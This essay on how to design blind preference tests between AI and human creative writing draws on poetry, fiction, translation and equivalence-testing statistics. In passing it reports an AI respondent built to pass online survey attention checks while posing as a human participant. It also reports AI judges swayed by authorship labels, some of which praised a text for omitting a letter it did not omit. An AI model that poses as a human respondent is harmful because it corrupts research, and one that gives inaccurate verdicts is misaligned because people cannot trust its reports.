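*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. Different people agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers showed them some pairs again after a delay, in the opposite order, every second rating was within a point of the first. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time.

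#### Checking that people have read the texts

Attention checks can identify judges who haven't read the texts. Researchers can ask a simple question about the plot, exclude anyone who answers faster than they could have read the texts, or include a pair of identical texts and ask whether they differ. A judge who passes has probably read the texts, but may still have no stable preference.

Disagreement with other judges is a poor sign of carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of chatbot answers. Those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, and the researchers took this as a sign of indecision. Removing everyone with unusual verdicts would exclude some of these people, who had put in more effort than most.

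AI has made attention checks less reliable. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of these checks. A supposed general reader in an online preference test could therefore be an AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that nobody has shown this happening on a large scale in managed panels such as Prolific, which track each account's behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but they are right that passing a check once is easier than keeping up a believable account for months.

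#### Agreement about faults and agreement about taste

Low agreement can also mean that both works are good. Hopkins and colleagues found that professionals judging AI designs agreed about obvious faults, such as illegible text, but relied more on personal taste once the designs were competent. If so, agreement should fall as AI improves. But Chakrabarty's MFA writers agreed more about quality when the AI excerpts came from the better, fine-tuned models.

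Judgements can also change when readers have time to think. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers rated the creativity of AI stories immediately and again after reflection. Stories with a clinical tone gained 0.30 points and melancholic ones lost 0.21. Readers who judge 20 pairs in an evening may be giving only their first impressions.

### Richards's experiment with anonymous poems

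Researchers noticed the influence of judges long before AI. *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907), in which 40 undergraduates ranked ten stories by Edgar Allan Poe, calls the method "as much a measure of the judges as of the judged".

The best-known early test gave readers far more time than most modern ones. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards handed out poems without their authors' names to audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere, mostly students of English. *Practical Criticism* (Richards, 1929) reports on thirteen of the poems, which he gave to some 400 students. They received four poems at a time and had a week to comment on them freely and anonymously. About 60% handed in comments, and few of those students had read any poem fewer than four times, even though Richards told them to count several readings in one sitting as one.

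Richards sorted the comments on each poem into favourable, unfavourable and non-committal. These are the results for seven of the thirteen.

| Poet | Favourable | Unfavourable | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| G. A. Studdert Kennedy | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Christina Rossetti | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| John Donne | 30% | 42% | 28% |
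| D. H. Lawrence | 19% | 66% | 15% |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow | 5% | 92% | 3% |

The students preferred the now little-known Pellew to Donne and Hopkins. They also liked the poem by Studdert Kennedy, a clergyman who told Richards that no critic could be harsher about his poems than he was. Bredin, in *I. A. Richards and the Philosophy of Practical Criticism*, quotes an account that calls the outcome "horrifying" and groups Rossetti with Donne and Hopkins as poets the students rejected, but slightly more than half of the comments on Rossetti's poem were favourable.

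Richards warned readers not to rely on the percentages, because people had liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons. He was more interested in the comments, which showed that many students could not work out what a poem meant. Others reacted to a familiar subject with a ready-made feeling, or applied a fixed rule about what poetry should be. He doubted that other audiences would do much better, and concluded that the standing of famous poets depends heavily on authority and would quickly change without their names.

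The students read each poem repeatedly, so carelessness can't easily explain these disagreements. Richards also found that the same person could read one poem perceptively and misread the next. Even an expert with an MFA may misread some excerpts, so a test needs several works per judge.

When Richards hid the poets' names from his students, he removed useful information as well as prejudice. He noted that reviewers of new verse can usually draw on much of the author's other work. Someone who has read twenty poems by Hopkins has learned how to read another, but Richards's students had only one.

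### What an excerpt leaves out

Readers of an excerpt have even less context, because they can't see the rest of the work. Mauk argues that nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph by Cormac McCarthy, so the relevant question is whether people would prefer a whole book by an AI imitator. He suspects that clarity and simple devices such as repetition count for more in an isolated paragraph than in a novel. Readers also can't tell from one paragraph whether a writer can keep track of several characters or invent a twist that makes sense.

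The data visualisation blog FlowingData noted that the passages in the New York Times quiz did not require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer passages would favour human writers for now.

Mauk writes that both groups in Chakrabarty's study strongly preferred human writing to writing by prompted AI, but only the MFA writers did. His main objection doesn't depend on this claim.

Chakrabarty and colleagues defend excerpts as a "building block" of longer work. People also write novels piece by piece, and companies such as Sudowrite already help customers assemble books from short AI passages. This is a good reason to test excerpts, since a novel with bad sentences is unlikely to be good. But winning excerpts may not be enough to make a winning novel, and the researchers' cost estimates exclude the human effort of turning excerpts into one.

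#### The cost of reading whole books

The strongest practical argument for excerpts is reading time. Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 newly published books for *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, averaging 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one book of that length takes six hours to read and a pair takes twelve. A pair of 450-word excerpts takes less than four minutes, so researchers can collect about 200 judgements of excerpts in the time it takes to get one comparison of two novels.

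Yang and Jin avoided the cost by using existing ratings and reviews. That works for published books, but the readers chose the books themselves and knew who wrote them, so their ratings cannot replace a blind test.

Other researchers use AI judges. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), AI systems wrote stories of 20 and 100 pages and language models scored them, while people checked only a sample of the scores and comments. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people scored complete long stories, but only 15, all written by AI. An AI judge's scores for style and creativity correlated weakly with the human scores (0.38), which is a reason not to replace human readers with AI judges on the qualities that matter most in literary tests.

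#### Does length favour human writers?

AI and human fiction differ in narrative choices as well as in style. *StoryScope* (2026) compared the narrative choices in human stories with those of five AI models. Even after the researchers edited the stories to reduce differences in style, these choices distinguished AI stories from human ones with a score of about 94 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. The five models also made similar choices to one another. A reader of one short passage would miss most of these differences. The study doesn't show whether readers would prefer the human stories.

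Excerpts can also put one side at a disadvantage. In the New York Times quiz, the human passages came from longer works, while Claude wrote passages to stand alone. A plain sentence in a novel may be moving because of something that happened 200 pages earlier, and it loses that effect in an excerpt. Chakrabarty's study largely avoids this problem because both the people and the models wrote excerpts to order.

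The translation study by Ferstler and colleagues found no extra advantage for human work at greater length, but translators don't have to invent a plot. A direct test would use complete stories of perhaps 3,000 words by people and by current models. Some readers would see only the first 400 words of each story and others would read the whole story, with experts and general readers in both groups. If AI won on the openings and lost on the complete stories with the same kind of reader, length would be the likely reason. Reading a full pair would take about 24 minutes, which is long but far less than a pair of novels would take.

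## Does the choice reflect quality or something else?

A reader may pick an AI story over a human one because it seems better, because it is easier to follow, or because the reader mistakes it for the human one. Developers may also have trained the model to win this kind of comparison. For general readers, the evidence is strongest for ease of reading. Mistaken guesses about authorship seem to add only a little to AI's win rate, and writing from a model with no training on people's preferences has won at least one comparison.

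### Ease of reading

The best-known evidence comes from Porter and Machery's 2024 study of poetry, which used ChatGPT 3.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five poems the model produced in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 people then read one poet's poems mixed with the imitations and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They judged AI poems to be human about 7 percentage points more often than they judged human poems to be human.

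In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by AI and five by humans, on 14 qualities. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI poems averaged 1.05 points higher for overall quality, and each of them scored above every human poem. The gap was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points. Originality was the only quality with no reliable difference.

Porter and Machery explain both results by how easy the AI poems were to understand. Inexperienced readers like a poem more when they can follow it. They also expect to like human poetry more than AI poetry, so when they enjoy a poem they conclude a person wrote it. When participants explained their guesses, they used phrases such as "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* quotes a participant who complained that lines by T. S. Eliot made no sense and did not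 "come from someone that has feelings".

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary a poem's difficulty while keeping everything else the same, and the AI and human poems differed in other ways. In the full set of 100 poems, 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. Readers who simply like rhyme would have given much the same ratings, including the AI poems' large lead in rhythm. Some of the human poems were also centuries old, and the researchers left out each poet's ten most popular works. About 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less.

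For some kinds of writing, such as recipes, being easy to read is also part of being good. But a test that allows only one reading will miss most of what admirers value in a poem that takes several readings to appreciate. Even extra time may not be enough. I. A. Richards gave his students a week with each set of poems, and they still preferred a minor poet to Donne and Hopkins.

Researchers could test how much ease of reading contributes to AI's lead by pairing human and AI poems of similar difficulty. If the lead disappeared in these pairs, ease of reading would be its likely cause.

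### Does liking come first, or guessing?

Read proposes the opposite order of events. People want to prefer human writing, so they guess from the style which of two passages is human, and then prefer that one. On this view, a preference test mostly measures how accurate people's rules for spotting AI are, and AI wins for now because many readers wrongly associate smooth prose with human authors. Read expects readers to start preferring clumsier prose once they learn to associate smooth prose with chatbots, and sees this beginning on social networks, where people are now suspicious of em dashes.

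Whether liking a work leads people to guess that it is human or the guess comes first, they should usually believe that their favourite is the human one, as Ferstler's readers did in 28 of 30 comparisons. Porter and Machery's statistics don't settle the order either. They found that AI poems were more likely to pass as human, but not after they adjusted for how highly each reader had rated the poems. This fits their account, in which liking leads to the guess, but readers may have silently guessed a poem's author before rating it.

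An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing what readers believe about AI style. Before the test, half the readers would see real examples of polished AI prose, and the other half would see real examples of clumsy prose from older models. Everyone would then choose between unlabeled passages, with polished AI writing paired against rougher human writing. The win rates below are invented.

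| Which comes first | AI win rate after polished examples | AI win rate after clumsy examples |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 56% | 56% |
| Guessing | 47% | 65% |

Readers' preferences may shape their guesses about who wrote a text, or their guesses may shape their preferences. An experiment could test this by showing readers ten polished paragraphs and telling them that AI wrote them. This would change their later guesses in either case, but it would change their choices only if guesses shape preferences. The experiment would also need a group that reads the same paragraphs without learning that AI wrote them, because reading ten polished paragraphs in a row might put anyone off polish.

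As a simpler check, researchers could pair a plain human passage with a difficult one and truthfully tell readers that people wrote both. A preference for the plain passage could not then come from a guess about which one AI wrote.

A study by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues counts against Read's account, at least outside literature. Judges of forum answers usually preferred the AI answer even though they found it less human-like, so they were not choosing whatever seemed most human.

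### What authorship labels do to a verdict

Researchers can measure more directly how much beliefs about authorship matter by labeling the same text as either human or AI work. In *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) did this with short stories and 1,682 adults. Each adult read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and for some readers this was false.

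Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones. Believing that a person had written an AI story raised its rating by a further 3%, so the label mattered less than the text. If the two effects simply add up, accurate labels would have roughly halved AI's lead on quality without reversing it. The evidence is limited because the comparison used only three AI stories and three human ones.

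In two follow-up experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. About 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other. Assuming about 450 people in each, 40% is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance, and many of those readers must have had the same wrong idea of what AI fiction looks like. Familiarity with fiction didn't help, but experience with AI systems did.

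The largest set of label experiments comes from Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans. They ran 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, according to University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, so any difference in ratings had to come from what readers believed. Learning that AI was involved lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried to reduce this penalty by varying the texts, and PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* lists some of the variations: poetry and prose, first and third person, and stories about humans, aliens, animals and robots. These changes did not reliably help, nor did presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator.

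Labels affect forced choices too. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, a preprint on their Queneau experiment, gave 13 AI models the same choice as their human readers. The models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The difference between true and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people. All 13 models reacted more strongly to the labels than people did on average.

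The table compares the effect of the label with the effect of the text itself. Cohen's d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and Cohen's h is a similar measure for two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium for both.

| Experiment | Effect of saying "human" instead of "AI" | AI text against human text, with labels balanced or averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery, poems | +0.81 points out of 7 (d = 0.51) | AI +1.05 points (d = 0.67) |
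| Sears and Weisberg, stories | About +3% | AI +6% for quality, +8% for engagement |
| University of Michigan, stories and poems | AI disclosure lowers evaluations by 6.2% | Not tested |
| Haverals and Martin, human judges | 13.7 percentage points (h = 0.28) | AI chosen 54.7% of the time |
| Haverals and Martin, AI judges | 34.3 percentage points (h = 0.70) | AI chosen 47.0% of the time |

For Haverals and Martin, the last column averages the results with true and swapped labels. Each text then carries the human label half the time, so the label's effect cancels out. The average for human judges is almost identical to their result without labels, when they chose the AI passages 55.3% of the time.

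When the passages carried true labels, people split almost evenly between them, so the labels only cancelled out the AI text's advantage. This contradicts one of Read's premises, that people consistently prefer whatever carries the human label.

It is unclear whether labels lead people to rate AI work lower or human work higher. Zhang and Gosline (2023) argue for the latter in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of persuasive writing. A forced choice between a text labelled "human" and a text labelled "AI" can't distinguish the two effects, because either would make people choose the "human" text more often.

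### How far wrong guesses could raise a win rate

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of an AI win could come from mistaken guesses. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, a label moved the human judges' choices by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Suppose two texts are equally good, and readers trust their own guesses as much as they would trust a label. A reader who correctly spots the AI text will choose it 43% of the time, and a reader who takes it for the human one will choose it 57% of the time. If readers guess right in only 40% of pairs, the lower of Sears and Weisberg's two figures, then

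AI win rate = 0.4 × 43% + 0.6 × 57% = 51.4%

That is a small lead. Every reader would have to guess wrong in every pair to produce the 57% preference for prompted AI that general readers showed in Chakrabarty's study.

The label may have a larger effect when people are asked what they like. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better fitted a named style, and readers can check some styles against the text. Porter and Machery's ratings suggest the effect could be twice as large. Even then, readers would have to be wrong about authorship in three out of four pairs for the effect to produce a win rate of 57%.

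The poetry ratings support the same conclusion. People judged AI poems to be human about 7 percentage points more often than human poems, and believing a poem was human raised its rating by 0.81 points. Together, these figures explain only about 0.06 points of the AI poems' 1.05-point lead. Both may be too low, since people may not have fully believed the labels and the gap in guesses may have been wider in the rating experiment, but doubling both would still explain only about a fifth of the lead.

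Read's account may better explain why AI loses. A reader who can recognise chatbot prose and dislikes it on principle will reject it in a blind test almost as if it were labelled. Chakrabarty's MFA writers tended to reject the excerpts that detection software scored as most machine-like. They may have disliked the clichés, or they may have recognised the source. If recognition played a part, the 27% rate at which they chose prompted AI understates how highly they would have rated the same sentences if they had thought a colleague wrote them.

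### Does blinding remove prejudice or information?

Researchers hide authorship so that people judge only the text. The best argument for doing this is that labels change people's opinions even of qualities that are the same whoever wrote the text. Porter and Machery's readers rated the same poems higher for rhythm and sound when they believed a human poet had written them.

An author label can lead AI judges to overlook a clear flaw. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. AI judges chose it in 29% of trials when it was labeled as AI-written and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written, and some praised it for leaving out the letter. Human readers chose it less often when it carried the human label (6 of 33) than when they knew that AI had written it (12 of 31). The human samples are small, but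 the results suggest that people rely less on a label when the text breaks a rule they can check.

People also decided faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds compared with 116 without them. They may have used the name as a shortcut instead of reading closely.

The argument against blinding is that a work's origin can be part of what readers reasonably value in it. A poem about a child's death may matter more to a reader if it is a parent's testimony. Knowing the source can also help people understand a text. Haverals and Martin cite research in which readers understood satire better when they knew what the author intended, and students engaged more with historical texts that had a visible author. A commenter on Read's essay argues more angrily that people in a blind tasting might choose antifreeze over a plain cracker because it tastes sweet, but only if nobody told them what it was.

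Experiments with swapped labels alone can't decide between these views. Someone who offers more for a painting after hearing that it is an original is using the information sensibly, even if the dealer lied. Similarly, a shift in ratings shows that readers use the label, but not that they are wrong to. The rhythm scores look like prejudice because readers can judge rhythm from the text itself. A lower score for how moving a poem is could reflect prejudice or something the reader cares about. The Michigan researchers found that people enjoyed AI work less and considered it less authentic, which fits either explanation.

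People's behavior can differ from their ratings. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to assess the beginning of a short story and then say how much money and work they would give to finish it. ChatGPT 4 had written the story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, but some readers believed that a person had. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* reports that people said they preferred the story when it carried a human label, yet most spent as much time and money on it either way. Part of the penalty for AI may therefore be an opinion that people express but don't act on. But the experiment used only one story, and unlike someone choosing which book to buy, people had already started reading it, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed doubts about the author.

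Writers disagree about this. Lasky, whose poems were in Porter and Machery's study, told the Washington Post that if people had a good experience with an AI poem, she didn't care who wrote it. Weisberg thinks AI can already write fiction that many readers find compelling, but argues that people also write to express themselves and to reflect, which a comparison of finished texts leaves out.

The right design depends on the claim being tested. A blind test is the right way to check whether AI prose is as good as human prose, sentence for sentence. But if AI books will be labeled, a test of whether readers will value them as much as human books should use honest labels too. For the style exercises, the 55% result without labels and the 48% result with true labels are both correct because they measure different things.

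### Training on people's choices

Developers tune many language models on people's choices between two answers, which is in a sense practice for preference tests. Read describes newspaper quizzes as games that language models are designed to excel at. The psychologist Cameron Jones, who was not involved in Sears and Weisberg's study, has a similar explanation for its results. According to Il Foglio, he told reporters that models learn to behave like an "average, inoffensive and accommodating" person who can appeal to almost anyone.

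Quick comparisons may reward particular features, such as a clear first sentence or a neat closing line, and training may increase those features at the expense of others. Readers do choose the AI text, so its wins are real. But a model tuned on short answers could do better on a paragraph than readers would think it deserved after reading a whole book by it.

Direct evidence that tuning models on human preferences explains readers' choices in fiction or poetry is hard to find, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. In an earlier study that Porter and Machery discuss, people rated poems by GPT-2, which predates routine preference tuning, below human ones. Readers later preferred poems by ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI had tuned in this way, but that model was also far larger and had learned from much more text. Different companies' models also make many of the same narrative choices, which could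 be explained equally well by tuning toward the average reader's taste or by training on much the same books.

Three results suggest that tuning on people's preferences is not the whole explanation. In the first, from Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno's data, business students preferred film synopses by BART-large to human ones 58% of the time. BART-large is a small model from 2019 that was trained to restore damaged text, not to match people's preferences, yet it did about as well with those students as prompted chatbots did with Chakrabarty's general readers. The human synopses did not set a high standard, but the result shows that AI can win a comparison without being tuned to people's preferences.

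Chakrabarty's fine-tuned models are stronger evidence. Fine-tuning removed most of the traits that detection software associates with chatbots. If readers had been choosing AI writing for those traits, its win rate should have fallen, but it rose among both general readers and MFA writers. The fine-tuned models still began as a chatbot tuned on preferences, so some effects of that earlier training may have remained and helped them win.

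Tuning a model on people's preferences doesn't guarantee that readers will prefer its writing. Ferstler's readers preferred human translations in about two-thirds of short passages, and critics hardly ever preferred a chatbot's story to one from the *New Yorker*. Tuned models may lose these comparisons because the people who choose between chatbot answers during training mostly judge help with emails and homework, and have different tastes from people who read literary fiction.

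In a proper test, researchers would take two copies of the same model, teach both to follow a brief by showing them example stories, and tune only one on people's choices. Readers would then compare each copy's stories with the same human stories. If the tuned copy won 60% of comparisons and the other 45%, the tuning would be responsible for AI's lead. Researchers could then ask the readers again after they had finished a much longer story by each copy. If the tuned copy kept its advantage, it had learned something readers value from the training. If not, the readers' earlier choices had mostly reflected a good first impression.

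## How could a test show that AI work equals human work?

A test can show that AI work equals human work only in the sense that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough judgements, on enough different works, to rule out a difference that large.

Researchers often look for a difference, fail to find one and conclude that there is none. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. Small or noisy studies usually yield no significant difference, whether or not a real difference exists.

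In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* (2025), Menon, Solomon and colleagues asked eight people to rate five statements by ChatGPT and five by real applicants for surgical training. None of the ratings differed significantly between the two sets, and the researchers suggest that the AI statements were comparable in quality. But they estimate that their study had only a 14% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They describe an earlier study of plastic surgery applications that also found no significant differences in ratings, although its reviewers would have offered interviews for 78% of the human statements and 58% of the AI ones.

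### How many judgements it takes to detect a lead

A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. If readers in general prefer AI stories 54% of the time, a test with 100 independent judgements will produce a significant result only about one time in ten.

Lee, whose study of ties in Chatbot Arena appeared earlier, gives a simple rule for planning a test. If the true win rate is 0.5 + δ, then

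judgements needed ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This gives 90% power with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The 2.63 comes from (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4, where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 1.28 sets the power.

| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 54% | 1,644 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 58% | 411 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. This number excludes ties, so if 30% of readers declare a tie, detecting a 56% win rate takes about 1,040 readings instead of 731.

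Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. A pilot that size can reveal a large lead, but it is unreliable for planning around a small one. For example, a result of 56% from 50 judgements is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide what size of lead would be worth detecting and plan the test for that.

Published comparisons of AI models often use too few prompts to detect differences as small as those they report. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 53 improvements in win rate from papers in which AI models judged other AI models. The median improvement was 7.0 percentage points. Anand estimated that with one AI judge, the benchmarks' usual 500 or 805 prompts can detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and 37 of the 53 improvements (70%) were smaller than that. With two judges, 27 (51%) were still too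 small to detect.

These percentages are approximate, because Anand measured the detectable difference with one set of judges and prompts and applied it to other people's studies. An improvement below the limit may still be real. But the limit is lenient, since a test would detect a true difference of exactly that size only about half the time. Anand also found that a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median improvement, so answer order alone could explain the whole result of a paper that didn't balance it.

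### Testing for equality

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, whereas a standard test assumes there is no difference. The researcher needs evidence to reject that starting assumption. For a preference test, the equivalence margin might be a win rate of 45% to 55%. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true rate of 45% or less and one to rule out 55% or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the works are equivalent within that margin. A 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between 45% and 55% leads to the same conclusion.

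| AI wins | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Equivalent within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 42% to 58% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 540 of 1,080 | 47.5% to 52.5% | Not shown | Yes |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.2% to 52.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 626 of 1,080 | 55.5% to 60.4% | Yes | No |

The first two results are both exact ties, but only the one with more judgements is evidence of equality, because no result from fewer than about 270 judgements can pass the test. In the third row, readers prefer the AI stories, but by less than the researcher had decided would matter.

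If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of independent judgements needed for 90% power is

(1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,080

The 0.05 is the distance from 50% to either edge of the margin. The first 1.645 limits the chance of falsely claiming equivalence to 5%. The second allows a 10% chance of failing to detect true equivalence, split between the two edges.

Equivalence is much harder to show if the true rate at which readers choose the AI story is slightly off 50%. At 52%, a test with 1,080 judgements will show equivalence only about 63% of the time, and bringing that back up to 90% takes about 2,400 judgements.

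Often it would not matter if the AI stories were better, so the researcher can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that they are not worse by more than the margin. The researcher then needs to rule out a win rate of 45% or less and can ignore the upper edge. ASTM's standard for preference tests describes the same idea for a company that wants to show its reformulated product is not "substantially" less preferred than another, and it distinguishes this from a test of parity. Because the test can fail at only one edge, the second 1.645 becomes 1.28, and the total falls to about 860 judgements. If the AI stories are slightly better, with a true win rate of 54%, the researcher needs only about 260.

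#### What happens to the ties

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalence test to see whether people notice a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's output. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. Each pair had one answer with the watermark and one without, and annotators could pick a winner or say that both were good or both were bad. The watermarked answer won 643 pairs and the plain one 620, a difference of 0.4 percentage points of all pairs. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 1.4, inside the 5-point margin chosen for equivalence. Analysed separately, Arabic narrowly failed the test because its interval reached 5.2.

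The researchers included ties in the total, reasoning that a tie is direct evidence that people can't see a difference. This makes equivalence much easier to show. In English, the watermarked answer won 124 of 2,000 pairs, lost 146 and tied the rest. Over all 2,000 pairs, that is a gap of 1.1 points, well within a 5-point margin. Among the 270 pairs with a winner, the watermarked answer won 46%, with an interval from 41% to 51%, which would fail a margin of 45% to 55%. With so few decisive pairs, the unwatermarked answer could have won 68% of them and the overall gap would still have been under 5 points.

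Their ties also included 1,157 pairs in which both answers were bad and 706 in which the three annotators all answered differently. Neither kind of tie is good evidence of equal quality. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat ties when they set the margin, because a 5-point margin means different things depending on which total they divide by.

#### Careless judges make equality easier to show

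People who click at random make a difference harder to find. That gives a researcher reason to exclude them from an ordinary test, but in an equivalence test they make the result the researcher is looking for more likely. Suppose 60% of the panel clicks at random, and the rest read carefully and choose the AI story only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 46%. If the equivalence margin is wider than 4 percentage points, a large enough sample will show that this is "equivalent" to 50%.

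Medical researchers call a study's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists a lack of assay sensitivity and small samples among the reasons why failing to find a difference proves little. As with the cartoon captions, researchers can check for assay sensitivity by including pairs of human works in which one is known to be much better.

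### Choosing the margin

There is no formula for choosing the margin, and earlier trials offer little guidance. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that trials using a difference in percentages had a median margin of 8 percentage points, but the margins ranged from 0.5 to 37.

Some researchers choose a margin partly by how large a sample they can collect. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared AI-written exam questions with questions from the SAT. It used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and explained that 0.1 would need impractically large samples. In Thurstone's simplest model, 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a win rate of about 55.6%, so a margin of 45% to 55% is slightly stricter.

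Others base the margin on how noisy the judgements are. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed a difference of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because annotators typically disagree by more than that. But readers as a whole can still care about a consistent 3-point difference even when two annotators disagree about single passages. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points, which is useful to readers who would have chosen a wider margin.

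A more promising approach bases the margin on how much people differ from each other. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, which tested whether a language model could replace one member of a group of human annotators without changing how well the group agreed. The model passed on film ratings but not on political fact-checks. For fiction, researchers could first compare human writers with their peers. If most graduates of writing programmes win between 40% and 60% of comparisons with other graduates, a model that wins 47% would not stand out among them. This approach is weak when the writers are very uneven, because the margin becomes so wide that almost any model could meet it.

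A margin can also be set at the smallest difference people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients start to say "slightly better" instead of "equal" when the difference reaches about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. However, readers may accept a difference they notice if the price is lower.

For creative work, the most defensible margin is probably one based on the decision the test will inform. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends asking expert clinicians and patients what the smallest important difference is. Researchers could likewise ask magazine editors, before the test, how strongly readers would have to prefer human stories for the editors to keep paying for them. If most would pay at 57 to 43 but not at 53 to 47, a lower limit of 45% for AI's share of the choices is reasonable. Editors at a literary quarterly and a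 puzzle magazine may well give different answers, in which case the same test result could establish equality for one magazine but not the other.

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting the equivalence bounds in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its bounds from its own data, so it presents them only as the effects it can rule out and doesn't declare anything equivalent.

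### Readers who judge many pairs

The figure of 1,080 assumes independent judgements, but one reader's answers tend to resemble each other. A reader who dislikes polished prose will probably reject the AI story again and again. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per reader and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same reader. A ρ of 0.05 sounds negligible. It means that readers' personal rates of choosing AI spread around the average with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 20 judgements each, roughly what Chakrabarty's readers made, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

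| Judgements per reader | Multiplier | Total judgements | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,300 | 260 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,570 | 157 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2,110 | 106 |

Asking each reader for more judgements can still make sense, because recruiting and screening people also costs money. But researchers who ignore the correlation between judgements from the same reader will report an interval that is too narrow and may declare equivalence too soon. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that for one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits.

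### Why a few pairs are not enough

Adding readers cannot make up for using too few works, a problem with the New York Times quiz, which had only five pairs. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same small set of items, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a maximum below 100%, which depends on the items and may be low.

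Suppose the AI's true win rate varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five pairs, the average win rate has a standard error of 20 / √5, or about 9 points, even if millions of people read each pair. An equivalence test with a margin of 45% to 55% and 90% power needs a standard error of 1.5 points, which takes at least 173 pairs.

The spread between pairs is larger when judges agree more. If everybody prefers the same story in each pair, every pair's win rate is near 0% or 100%. A spread of 20 points around an average of 50% corresponds to a kappa of 0.16, slightly above the values for quality among Chakrabarty's general readers. Expert judges agree more, so a test with experts needs more works. The MFA writers' kappa of 0.67 for fine-tuned AI corresponds to a spread of about 41 points, which raises the minimum to about 725 pairs.

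The writers are also a sample. If writers' average results have a standard deviation of 10 points across writers, the test needs at least 44 writers, however many stories each one supplies. A panel of 28 would be too small for this margin.

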